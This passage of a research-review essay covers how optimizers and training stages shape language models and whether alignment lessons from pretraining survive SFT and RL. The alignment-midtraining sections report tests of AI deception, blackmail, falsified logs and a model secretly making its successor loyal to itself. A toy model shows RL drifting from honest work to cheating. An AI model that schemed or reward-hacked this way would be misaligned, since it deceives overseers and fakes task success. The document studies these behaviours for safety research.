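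SGD subtracts the learning rate times the gradient. AdamW also keeps two running averages for every weight. If g is the latest gradient for a weight, the update is

m = β₁ × old m + (1 − β₁) × g

v = β₂ × old v + (1 − β₂) × g²

new weight = (1 − ηλ) × old weight − η × m / (√v + ε)

Here m, the *momentum*, averages recent gradients, and v averages their squares. Dividing by √v gives each weight its own step size. The λ term slowly shrinks the weights, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. (AdamW also corrects both averages early in training, because they start from zero.)

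Suppose one weight has a gradient of 0.001 at every step and another has a gradient of 0.1. SGD moves the second weight 100 times as far as the first. AdamW moves both by about η per step, because m and √v are equal when the gradient is constant. If a third weight's gradient alternates between +0.1 and −0.1, the positive and negative gradients mostly cancel in m. With β₁ = 0.9, AdamW moves that weight by only about 5% of η per step.

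Muon, a newer optimizer, updates a whole weight matrix at once. The momentum for those weights is also a matrix, so it can be written as a sum of simple patterns of different strengths. Muon keeps the patterns but makes them about equally strong, so strengths of 10, 1 and 0.1 would all become roughly 1.

Optimizers can also reach different solutions from the same data. *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (Qu, Huang and Horvath, 2026) proves this for a simple problem that many sets of weights solve perfectly. For example, a model might have to turn the inputs 3 and 1 into 10 by multiplying each by a weight and adding the results. Starting from zero, a simplified version of Adam (AdamW's predecessor) ends with the weights 2.5 and 2.5, while a simplified Muon ends with 3 and 1. Both give 10, but if the inputs are swapped, the Adam-trained model still gives 10 and the Muon-trained model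 gives 6.

### Which optimizers developers use

Some developers now use more than one optimizer within a single stage. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) lists Muon for most of the network but AdamW for several components, including the layer that predicts the next token. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) replaces Adam with a third method in that layer as well, and applies Muon separately to different parts of some matrices. Developers of the Kimi and GLM models also use Muon. According to Qu and colleagues, most open models are still pretrained with Adam. T5, one of the models in the cross-tuning experiment, was pretrained with a memory-saving variant of Adam.

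So "the same optimizer" is only roughly true. Premise 2 survives, because all of these methods start from the gradient of a loss.

Using different optimizers for pretraining and SFT seems to make the model modestly worse. Qu and colleagues pretrained one small model with Muon and another with Adam, then tried both optimizers for fine-tuning each one. Each model did slightly better with the optimizer it was pretrained with. Liu, Wang and Zhang (2026) found in *Optimizer-Model Consistency* that keeping the same optimizer also reduces forgetting. They think this is because each optimizer shapes the network's activations differently, and updates from the same optimizer disturb them less.

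*The Ephemeral Cost of Switching Optimizers Across LLM Training Stages* (Zhao, Wertheimer and colleagues, 2026) tested intermediate cases by choosing randomly between AdamW and Muon at each step, with seven probabilities in pretraining and the same seven in SFT. When both stages used the same probability, the model again forgot less of the pretraining text, but its benchmark scores didn't consistently improve. In the even smaller models of *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap* (2026), the fine-tuning optimizer mattered after pretraining with AdamW but hardly at all after pretraining with Muon.

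The pretrained weights therefore reflect the optimizer as well as what the model learned from the text, and the optimizer's effect on the weights can change how the model responds to later training.

### Reinforcement learning with plain SGD

Researchers have long considered SGD a poor choice for training large transformers, the type of network behind language models, but that view comes mostly from supervised training. In *Do We Need Adam?*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2026), the group that had found that RL updates small subnetworks, tested that view in RL by training three models with GRPO on 35,000 mathematics problems. Besides SGD and AdamW, they used SGD with momentum, which lacks AdamW's individual step sizes, and RMSProp, which has the step sizes but no momentum.

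The table shows average scores on five mathematics benchmarks and one set of science questions. The limit is the maximum response length in the test, in thousands of tokens.

| Model and limit | AdamW | SGD | SGD with momentum | RMSProp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, 3K | 55.6 | 55.8 | 47.1 | 57.5 |
| Qwen3-8B, 8K | 69.5 | 70.0 | 67.3 | 71.1 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, 3K | 46.0 | 48.6 | 48.9 | 46.8 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, 8K | 58.2 | 56.8 | 57.7 | 59.0 |
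| Llama 3.1 8B, 3K | 29.2 | 29.4 | 27.4 | 29.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 8K | 27.6 | 29.6 | 27.9 | 28.4 |

SGD did about as well as AdamW, and most of the differences are too small to rank the two. Two of the benchmarks have only 30 problems each, so solving one more problem on either would raise the average by 0.56 points, more than SGD's lead of 0.2 in the first row. SGD also kept up with AdamW when PPO replaced GRPO and in a longer run of 500 steps, and it did better on programming.

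SGD needed a learning rate of 0.1, compared with 0.000001 for AdamW. The actual step sizes differ less than the learning rates do, because AdamW divides by √v, which is tiny here and makes its steps far larger.

To see why SGD worked, Mukherjee and colleagues compared each new gradient with the accumulated momentum in SFT and in RL. The cosine similarity, which is 1 when the two point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated, was 0.997 in SFT and −0.007 in RL. These figures come from one model at one step of training, so they may not be typical.

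They attribute this to the model writing new responses as it changes, which quickly makes old gradients out of date. Noise could produce the same pattern. Fan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Muon Beyond Pretraining*, found that GRPO's gradients are much noisier than those of SFT, partly because each response gets only one reward. If most of each gradient is noise, successive gradients will look unrelated even when the best direction stays the same. But then momentum should help by averaging out the noise, and RMSProp, which is roughly AdamW without momentum, scored higher than AdamW in every row of the table. This somewhat supports the idea that old gradients go out of date, although the researchers tried two learning rates for RMSProp and only one for AdamW.

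The evidence about individual step sizes is weaker. Mukherjee and colleagues found that √v varied 22 times as much between weights in SFT as in RL, and took this as a sign that RL has less need for separate step sizes. But smaller gradients would also reduce this variation, even if they were just as uneven relative to their size. In one of their own RL runs, AdamW's step sizes for different weights ranged over a factor of about 1,000, but this apparently made little difference to the scores.

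Replacing the optimizer did affect how many weights changed. In training on mathematics, AdamW visibly changed about 9% of the weights in Qwen3-8B, while SGD changed about 0.01%. Much of this difference comes from rounding, because AdamW enlarges the steps of weights with small gradients, making more of the changes large enough to survive rounding. The small subnetworks found in earlier work on RL therefore depend on the optimizer as well as on RL.

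For SFT, the evidence about SGD comes from separate experiments by Liu and colleagues. They found that GPT-2, a small older model, could learn new tasks reasonably well with SGD, but forgot significantly more than with AdamW or Muon for the same amount of learning. The contrast with RL is incomplete because Mukherjee and colleagues tested reasoning and programming after RL, but not the loss of older abilities.

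### Muon in reinforcement learning

Results for Muon in RL conflict. When Fan and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B with GRPO, AdamW steadily improved its accuracy in mathematics, while Muon reduced it to almost zero. They attribute the collapse to noise, because Muon makes weak patterns in the gradient as strong as the rest, and most of the weak patterns in RL are noise. But Zhao and colleagues trained the same model with GRPO on other mathematics problems, using the best learning rate they found for each optimizer, and raised its score on a standard test from 51.2% to 77.8% with AdamW and 78.2% with Muon. The collapse therefore probably came from particular settings and doesn't show that Muon is unsuitable for RL in general.

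A difference in step size can also make one optimizer look better than another. Ruan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Muon Help Agentic Reinforcement Learning?*, trained small models to do simulated household tasks. In one comparison, Muon raised the success rate late in training from 29% to 55%. However, its steps were about 3.5 times as large as AdamW's, and the gain disappeared in a control run that matched the step sizes.

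### Learning without gradients

ES is a bigger change than any switch between optimizers. At each step, the program makes 30 copies of the model and adds different random noise to the weights of each. It scores every copy on the same prompts, then moves the original model towards the noise in the copies that did well and away from the noise in those that did badly:

new weights = old weights + α × average of (Z × noise)

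Z has the same formula as GRPO's advantage, but it compares the scores of whole models instead of single responses. The program then discards the copies, so no population evolves, despite the name. On average, the weights still move roughly along the gradient of the reward, though individual steps are mostly noise. Selection on small mutations can follow a gradient in much the same way.

Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct with ES and with GRPO, using 200 examples for each of four tasks. GRPO used AdamW and no KL penalty. The table gives accuracy in percent after training on each task separately.

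| Task | Before | GRPO | ES, 100 steps | ES, 300 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic puzzles | 20.5 | 74.5 | 75.1 | 78.6 |
| Mathematics | 61.8 | 68.8 | 72.4 | 74.0 |
| Chemistry | 63.4 | 74.9 | 68.1 | 76.5 |
| Yes-or-no reading questions | 83.7 | 86.6 | 87.2 | 88.1 |

ES with 100 steps was about as accurate as GRPO overall but used 3.7 times as much computation. With 300 steps, it used about 11 times as much as GRPO.

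The researchers then trained the model on the four tasks one after another, with 100 steps of ES per task, and tested it on two benchmarks not used in training. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the score fell by 3.7 points with ES and rose by 0.8 with GRPO. On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions exactly, the score rose by 2.2 points with ES and fell by 1.3 with GRPO. The MMLU result is much more reliable because MMLU has 14,042 questions, so a fall of 3.7 points means about 520 fewer correct answers. IFEval has only 541 prompts, so the changes there amount to about 12 more correct answers with ES and about seven fewer with GRPO.

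### A random walk through the weights

After the first task, ES had moved the weights 87 times as far from their starting point as GRPO had. After the later tasks, it had moved them 91 to 107 times as far. Yet the model had learned similar skills with both methods.

Hoy and colleagues explain the distance as a random walk. Most changes to a model's weights have almost no effect on the reward for a particular task. ES can't tell whether such a change is useful, but it still takes a small random step in that direction, because the noise from 30 copies doesn't average out to exactly zero. If the reward didn't depend on the weights at all, the expected squared distance would be

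α² × number of steps × number of weights / number of copies

With α = 0.00075, 100 steps, 4.02 billion weights and 30 copies, this gives a distance of about 86.8, and the measured distance after the first task was 87.3. After 400 steps, the prediction is about 174 and the measurement was 173. Pure noise would therefore produce nearly all of the movement. A typical weight moves only about 0.0014 in the first 100 steps, but the total distance is large because it combines the movements of four billion weights.

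ES can still learn because steps in a useful direction keep pointing the same way and add up. After 100 steps, progress in that direction is about 100 times as large as after one. Steps in a useless direction partly cancel, so the typical distance grows only tenfold. But there are so many useless directions that together they account for almost all of the total distance.

More surprisingly, when Hoy and colleagues averaged the weights of the ES model and the GRPO model in different proportions, they found no *loss barrier*, which is a drop in performance when two models are mixed. Some mixtures did better than either model. A barrier should appear if good solutions are isolated from each other. The same account explains why there was none, because the two models differ mainly in directions that hardly affect the tasks, so moving from one to the other does little harm.

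General knowledge is more sensitive to changes in the weights. When the researchers moved the weights in random directions, performance on the two outside benchmarks declined much as it did along the ES direction. So the loss probably had little to do with the new tasks and happened because ES moved the weights so far that the noise began to do damage.

This process is similar to genetic drift, in which changes that selection neither favours nor opposes accumulate by chance. In this respect ES resembles evolution more than GRPO does, though nobody chose the reward or the training examples to produce that resemblance.

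### How badly evolution strategies forget

Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) reached a more negative conclusion about ES in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on arithmetic puzzles while tracking its score on HellaSwag, a test of common sense. With ES, the model made nearly all its progress on the puzzles in about the first 200 steps, but its HellaSwag score kept falling after that and ended about 10% below its best level. With GRPO, the HellaSwag score stayed stable.

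The length of training explains part of the difference between the two studies. By the random-walk formula, a typical weight under Abdi and colleagues' settings would have moved about 0.0013 after 200 steps, which is close to the movement after 100 steps in the other study, and about 0.0020 after 500 steps. The extra steps added noise but did not improve skill. Hoy and colleagues also saw clear losses on earlier tasks when they used 300 steps per task instead of 100.

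But stopping at 100 steps doesn't always prevent forgetting. When Hoy and colleagues repeated the experiment with Llama-3.2-3B, ES raised accuracy on the arithmetic puzzles to 37.4%, but training on the other three tasks then lowered it to 20.3%. With GRPO, accuracy rose from 37.8% to 40.3% during that later training. The Llama results come from a single run, but even with Qwen, puzzle accuracy under ES fell by an average of almost 10 points over three runs, and the drop varied widely between them.

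ES may also be a less dependable way to learn. Abdi and colleagues describe it as within three or four points of GRPO, which is true of most of their comparisons. But when they trained Llama-3.2-1B on the puzzles, ES reached 15.2% and GRPO reached 37.6%.

Their GRPO runs had a small KL penalty, which might have protected the older abilities. But the GRPO runs in the other study had no penalty and still didn't reduce general knowledge, so the penalty is probably not the main reason.

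These results limit two explanations of why RL forgets so little. One is that the model learns from its own responses. ES also scores responses written by slightly altered copies of the model, so learning from its own responses isn't enough to prevent forgetting. The other is that forgetting depends on how far the model's answers on the new task have moved, as measured by KL divergence. After training on the puzzles, Hoy and colleagues found an average divergence on that task of 0.21 for ES and 0.38 for GRPO. On chemistry, which the model hadn't yet trained on, it was 0.13 for ES and 0.04 for GRPO. One method can therefore change the model's answers less than another on the new task but more elsewhere. Abdi and colleagues likewise found KL divergence a less reliable guide to forgetting when they compared ES with GRPO.

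### Whether a new mechanism makes a new channel

These experiments offer some support to both sides of the argument. If the stages were a single process, the same change of optimizer should have much the same effect in each. Zhao and colleagues made the most direct comparison. For a model pretrained with Muon, replacing AdamW with Muon in SFT raised the average score on six benchmarks from 24.7 to 27.6, but the same replacement in RL on that model made no clear difference to mathematics scores. The tests differed between the stages, and for a model pretrained with AdamW the choice of optimizer didn't matter much at either stage. Together with the results for SGD, this is moderate evidence that RL and SFT have different optimizer requirements.

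A defender of the objection can reply that the data explain this difference, since they make RL gradients noisy and quick to change. This is probably right, so the result isn't independent of the differences in source and amount. But the claim that the stages have "merely different data" is then harder to maintain, since the data affect which update rules work well.

The comparison of ES with GRPO supports the objection's assumption that mechanisms matter. With the same model, tasks and reward for correct answers, ES changed far more of the network than GRPO did, and the model lost more of its general knowledge. Predicting the side effects of training therefore requires knowing how the weights change as well as what the model is learning from.

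A different mechanism doesn't necessarily make a different channel. In both cases the model tried to solve problems and a program marked its answers. If each update rule counted as a separate channel, DeepSeek-V4's pretraining would be two channels, because Muon updates some weights and AdamW updates others.

Suppose a developer pretrained a model with AdamW and then used ES for all the training that rewards correct answers. The stages would no longer share an update rule, so premise 2 would be false. But the case for comparing pretraining with genes would be no stronger. If anything, the mechanisms would be reversed, since random variation and selection, which drive genetic evolution, would now drive the stage that corresponds to individual learning.

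## Whether what one stage teaches survives the next

Even if a developer gave every stage its own optimizer, a later stage could overwrite what the model learned in an earlier one. Researchers have studied how often this happens by adding documents with a known message to pretraining or midtraining, then checking whether the documents still affect the model after later training.

### Documents about well-behaved AI

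In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether what people write about AI affects how AI models behave. They trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, using 500 billion tokens for pretraining and 50 billion for midtraining. They trained one model on ordinary text. For others, they added about 1% synthetic documents, such as news stories, research papers and film plots, in which an AI faces a dilemma. The AI does what its developers would want (the aligned choice) in some of these documents but not in others.

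Each test question had two options. In one question, the model is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or, secretly, to the model's own. The ordinary model chose the misaligned option 45% of the time, close to the 50% that guessing would produce. Misaligned documents raised this to 51%, and aligned documents cut it to 9%. The aligned documents also cut the rate from 40% to 6% on a second set of questions for which nobody had written matching documents, so the model hadn't just memorised answers.

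All the models then went through identical SFT and DPO, which weakened the effect without removing it. When the prompt told the models that they were AI assistants, the gap between the ordinary model and the one with aligned documents shrank from 36 percentage points to 29. This wasn't a very demanding test of survival, because the safety examples in post-training mostly concerned users' harmful requests, while the test questions concerned deception and power-seeking by the AI itself. Post-training also didn't include RL.

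### Early and late documents

Tice and colleagues also inserted the documents at different points. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned option, in percent.

| Added documents | When | Before SFT and DPO | After SFT and DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 44.7 | 41.0 |
| Aligned | Throughout | 9.2 | 12.4 |
| Aligned | During midtraining | 6.0 | 20.2 |
| Aligned | After midtraining | 0.9 | 14.4 |
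| Misaligned | Throughout | 50.8 | 26.8 |
| Misaligned | During midtraining | 67.2 | 46.8 |
| Misaligned | After midtraining | 73.5 | 47.5 |

The fairest comparison is between the two late insertions, because both used the same 500 million tokens of documents. Aligned documents had more effect when they came after midtraining, and they kept this advantage after SFT and DPO. With misaligned documents, the advantage had practically gone by then. But the documents were also more concentrated after midtraining, when they made up half of the text rather than about 1%, and this may be why they worked better.

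The models that saw documents throughout had about ten times as many of them, so their results can't be attributed to timing. But they show that a model's behaviour before a stage is a poor guide to its behaviour afterwards. Of the three models with aligned documents, the one that saw them throughout chose the misaligned option most often before SFT and least often at the end.

The model that saw misaligned documents throughout ended up better behaved than the ordinary model, by 14 points. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour makes it easier for post-training to target. If so, pretraining had a lasting effect on how the model responded to later training, much as OLMo and T5 picked up opposite belief biases from the same fine-tuning data. This is limited evidence, because there was only one run of each model and this one's score had already dropped, for no clear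 reason, early in midtraining.

*When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) varied timing over a wider range. The researchers pretrained smaller models on harmless text and began adding safety material at the start, after 20% of pretraining or after 60%. The material included examples of refusals and harmful texts rewritten to explain the dangers. With ordinary text generation, the models that started at 20% or 60% were the safest, both straight after pretraining and after instruction tuning. These models saw less safety material than those that started earlier, so quantity can't explain the result. But starting at the beginning worked best when the researchers generated text with a search method that avoids passages the model flags as harmful, so there doesn't seem to be one best time to start.

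### OpenAI's test

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) used Tice and colleagues' documents on a much more capable model, similar to o4-mini. One copy was trained on 230,000 aligned documents, about 340 million tokens, and another on 230,000 misaligned ones. A third copy received neither set. All three then went through SFT and RL on mathematics, coding and reasoning questions, with no safety training.

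The three copies ranked in the expected order on Tice and colleagues' own questions, but the gaps between them were smaller, and smaller still on the questions without matching documents.

The effect looked quite different in chat. OpenAI tested, among other things, whether the models deceived users, followed its published rules and resorted to blackmail. The aligned and misaligned copies scored about the same on all but two of these tests, and each did better on one of those. Both did at least as well as the copy with no extra documents. OpenAI suggests that the documents may have made the subject of alignment more prominent to the model, whether the AIs in them behaved well or badly.

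In agentic tests, where the model takes a series of actions to carry out a task, the average scores of the three copies did not differ significantly. The aligned copy did best on two of the tests, including one about falsifying logs, and worst on another.

### Why the results differ

The two studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Both found that the documents still affected multiple-choice answers after post-training. Model size therefore can't be the whole explanation, and RL can't simply have erased everything the documents taught. (RL doesn't always swamp what came before it: Gemini's safety scores were much the same with and without its later training.)

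The kind of test is a better explanation. Tice and colleagues didn't run agentic tests, which their small models couldn't have handled. A story about an AI that admits a mistake may teach a model which option to pick when a test question offers the same choice. It may teach much less about what to do halfway through a coding job, where the model isn't told that it has a choice to make.

The amount and content of RL may matter too. OpenAI's RL included programming, and some of its agentic tests were impossible programming tasks that create an incentive to cheat. The model therefore had plenty of opportunity to form new habits in this kind of work during RL, and OpenAI found that further RL affected the chat and agentic scores more than the documents did.

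When the documents are added seems to matter less. OpenAI added its documents between pretraining and SFT, close to the latest point in training at which Tice and colleagues added theirs, which worked well on multiple-choice questions. But nobody has tested whether the effects of documents spread through all of pretraining would survive heavy RL and extend to agentic behaviour, and OpenAI says adding them earlier might work better.

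The content of the documents may also affect whether what they teach lasts. Anthropic reports in *Teaching Claude why* (2026) that alignment improved with training on stories about AIs behaving admirably or on documents about Claude's constitution, its written account of the values it wants the model to have. The improvement persisted through RL. In 2025, Anthropic had found that documents about reward hacking, which means getting a high score without really doing the task, made models hack more or less depending on their message, and that the change often persisted through further training. So the effects of documents about principles may survive later training better than those of documents about particular choices. However, Tice and colleagues found that fictional stories did much worse than their scenario documents, at least on their own questions. Geodesic Research, the group behind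 their study, now says that alignment pretraining is "not a one-size-fits-all solution" once a model goes through production post-training.

### Knowing a rule and following it

In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) tested when such effects break down. They invented a world in which an AI assigns crews to trading voyages. Some models were midtrained on documents about dispatchers who follow a charter, which shares out work by rules and never mentions cost. Others were midtrained on documents about dispatchers who choose the cheapest crews. All the models then went through SFT, ending with 8,192 worked examples in which the crew chosen under the charter was also the cheapest.

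When the researchers later made the two conflict, the models mostly acted on what they had read in midtraining. The charter model followed the charter 90% of the time, and the profit model chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time. So SFT on thousands of examples left the earlier lesson in place.

The researchers then changed 164 of the examples, or 2%, so that they favoured the opposite motive. The charter model then followed the charter 13% of the time, down from 90%, and the profit model chose the cheapest crew 46% of the time, down from 92%.

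The charter model's earlier training was not entirely overwritten. The model could still recite the charter, and still said that it preferred following rules to making a profit, about as often as before, but it had lost the habit of acting on the charter or that preference. People can also remember every rule of a religion they no longer practise.

It also makes sense that so few examples had such a large effect. The other 98% fitted both motives equally well, so only those 164 examples distinguished between them. They were also direct demonstrations of the task, whereas the documents mostly described it.

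RL weakened the charter's influence even without any conflicting examples. Baines and colleagues used a different model to compare SFT and RL on tasks where both motives led to the same answer. After SFT, the charter documents raised the rate of following the charter by 34 points over a control model. After RL without written reasoning, they raised it by only 8, and both models mostly chose the cheapest crew. In a version with written reasoning, the model sometimes quoted the charter word for word but still picked the cheapest crew. One possible reason is that finding the lowest price is easier than applying several rules in order, so attempts that used price may have earned rewards more reliably. The researchers didn't test this explanation.

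### Survival between two rounds of the same training

An earlier lesson can survive even when both rounds of training use the same method. Plaut (2026), in *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, used DPO to train four models on simulated tool-use tasks, first to act safely and then to be helpful. In one task, a user asks for a larger dose of a diabetes drug for a patient but doesn't give the amount. Before the safety training, one model guessed a dose and entered it in the record. Afterwards, it asked what the dose should be.

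Plaut measured how much of the safety training lasted with

persistence = (safety after both rounds − safety after helpfulness training only) / (safety after safety training only − safety after helpfulness training only)

Suppose a model scores 2.4 on the benchmark's scale from 0 to 3 after safety training, 1.4 after helpfulness training, and 2.24 after safety training followed by helpfulness training. The persistence is then (2.24 − 1.4) / (2.4 − 1.4), or 84%, which is also the average that Plaut found. In the opposite order, an average of only 4% or 11% of the gains in helpfulness survived the safety training, depending on the strength of the KL penalty.

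The penalty was equally strong in both rounds, so it doesn't explain why safety lasted and helpfulness didn't. Plaut can't rule out that the helpfulness training was ineffective. A model trained for safety may also have already been close to a good strategy for helpfulness, so the second round had little to change. Either way, only one round had a lasting effect, even though both used the same algorithm on the same kind of data.

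Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, found the same kind of persistence in a far simpler setting. They used PPO to train small networks to find an object in a maze, such as a red diamond, and then trained most of them again with a different object as the goal. Given a choice between two new objects, the networks still favoured the colour or shape of their first goal, even if the second goal shared neither. When the two goals had a feature in common, the networks' preference for that feature grew stronger, and they learned much less about whatever was new in the second goal. As a result, reversing the order of training could change a network's final preferences.

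If later training completely erased what a stage taught, that would count against treating the stage as a separate channel. But survival isn't enough to show that a stage is separate, since what one round of PPO teaches could survive a second round, and nobody would call the two rounds separate channels. These experiments do weaken the argument from premise 3, because they show that overwriting is often partial and sometimes hardly happens.

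### What reinforcement learning builds on

An earlier stage can also affect a model by determining what a later stage has to work with. In *Echo Chamber*, Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025) trained models of 150 million and 1 billion weights from scratch so that they would know exactly what was in the pretraining data. The data included mathematics solutions in three recognisable formats, two in different styles of code and one in ordinary language. The researchers then ran RL on school mathematics problems, rewarding only correct answers.

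The reward did not depend on format, but in almost every run the model soon settled on one of the three formats and largely stopped using the others. In a small model pretrained on all three, this happened within the first pass through the problems, when accuracy also rose the most.

The winning format was usually the most accurate one, but not always. One small model began RL with 62% of its solutions in the first code style and 28% in the second, but ended up using the second, which was more accurate. The researchers then doubled the amount of the first style in pretraining. The new model began RL with a similar mix, and the second style was still more accurate, but the first style won and final accuracy was lower. A model with a billion weights, pretrained on all three formats, settled on ordinary language, although that was its least common format at the start and not its most accurate.

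So pretraining influenced the outcome of RL in ways that didn't show in the model's initial answers. RL also did more than amplify a format. After RL on the easy problems, the larger models did better on harder problems from a different test, with one model improving from 33.4% to 43.8%.

A toy model by Geodesic Research helps explain when the starting point matters. If two behaviours earn the same reward, the likelier one tends to take over, as in the example with answers B and C. Geodesic extends this to motives. Suppose one motive is to help the user and another is to get a high score, and both lead to the same actions in training. Both then earn the same reward, so whichever is stronger at the start comes to dominate. As with reward-seeking, models that end up with different motives look the same until those motives call for different actions.

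If the rewards differ, the starting point only delays the outcome. In another of Geodesic's examples, an honest attempt at a task succeeds 80% of the time and cheating always succeeds. The earlier formula for the expected RL gradient shows what happens to a model that rarely cheats:

| | Honest attempt | Cheating | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 0.8 | 1 | 0 |
| Probability early in training | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.35 |
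| Gradient early in training | +0.162 | +0.024 | −0.186 |
| Probability later | 0.97 | 0.03 | 0 |
| Gradient later | −0.006 | +0.006 | 0 |

At first, RL mostly strengthens honest attempts, because they are much more common than cheating. Once failures have disappeared, the average reward is slightly above 0.8, so honest attempts earn less than average and RL begins to replace them with cheating. The change is slow, and a developer who stopped training early might miss it.

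Geodesic stresses that none of this proves anything about language models, and the results of *Echo Chamber* show that real models are less predictable. Still, the toy model fits much of the evidence. It implies that earlier lessons should last longest where later training neither reinforces nor opposes them. That was roughly true of Tice and colleagues' post-training, and of Baines and colleagues' SFT until they changed 2% of the examples. The toy model doesn't fit the charter's weak influence after RL as easily, unless price had an advantage that the researchers didn't intend.

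### Whether interaction counts against separate channels

A defender of the objection could argue that this dependence between stages is a sign of a single channel. If the effect of RL depends on pretraining, and the effect of pretraining can reverse after SFT, separating their contributions may seem artificial.

The same argument would count against dual inheritance theory, because genes and culture also depend on each other. In populations that kept dairy animals, genes for digesting milk in adulthood spread because herding had made them useful, and herding was more useful to people who had the genes. The benefit can't be divided into a percentage from the genes and a percentage from herding, since neither would have done much alone. Herding is still cultural, though, because people can learn it from neighbours who aren't their relatives, and a child can inherit the genes without learning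 to herd.

Researchers can vary a language model's midtraining and fine-tuning separately, which is what matters here. Baines and colleagues gave the same fine-tuning examples to models with different midtraining, and different examples to models with the same midtraining. Both changes affected behaviour. But they couldn't assign each stage a fixed share of the effect, because midtraining mattered enormously when the examples were ambiguous and much less when a few were unambiguous. The Swedish turnout study had the same difficulty with upbringing.

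But interaction isn't evidence for separate channels either, because it can also occur within one channel. Brown and Young's networks showed strong order effects with one algorithm and one kind of task, and two chapters of the same textbook can interact if readers need the first to understand the second.

Genes and culture influence each other, since culture can change which genes spread over many generations. Within a single language model, earlier stages affect later ones but not the reverse. Pretraining affects what RL can do, but RL can't change the text on which the model was pretrained. It can affect only the pretraining of later models, when developers use a finished model to write or filter those models' training data, as Qwen's developers did.
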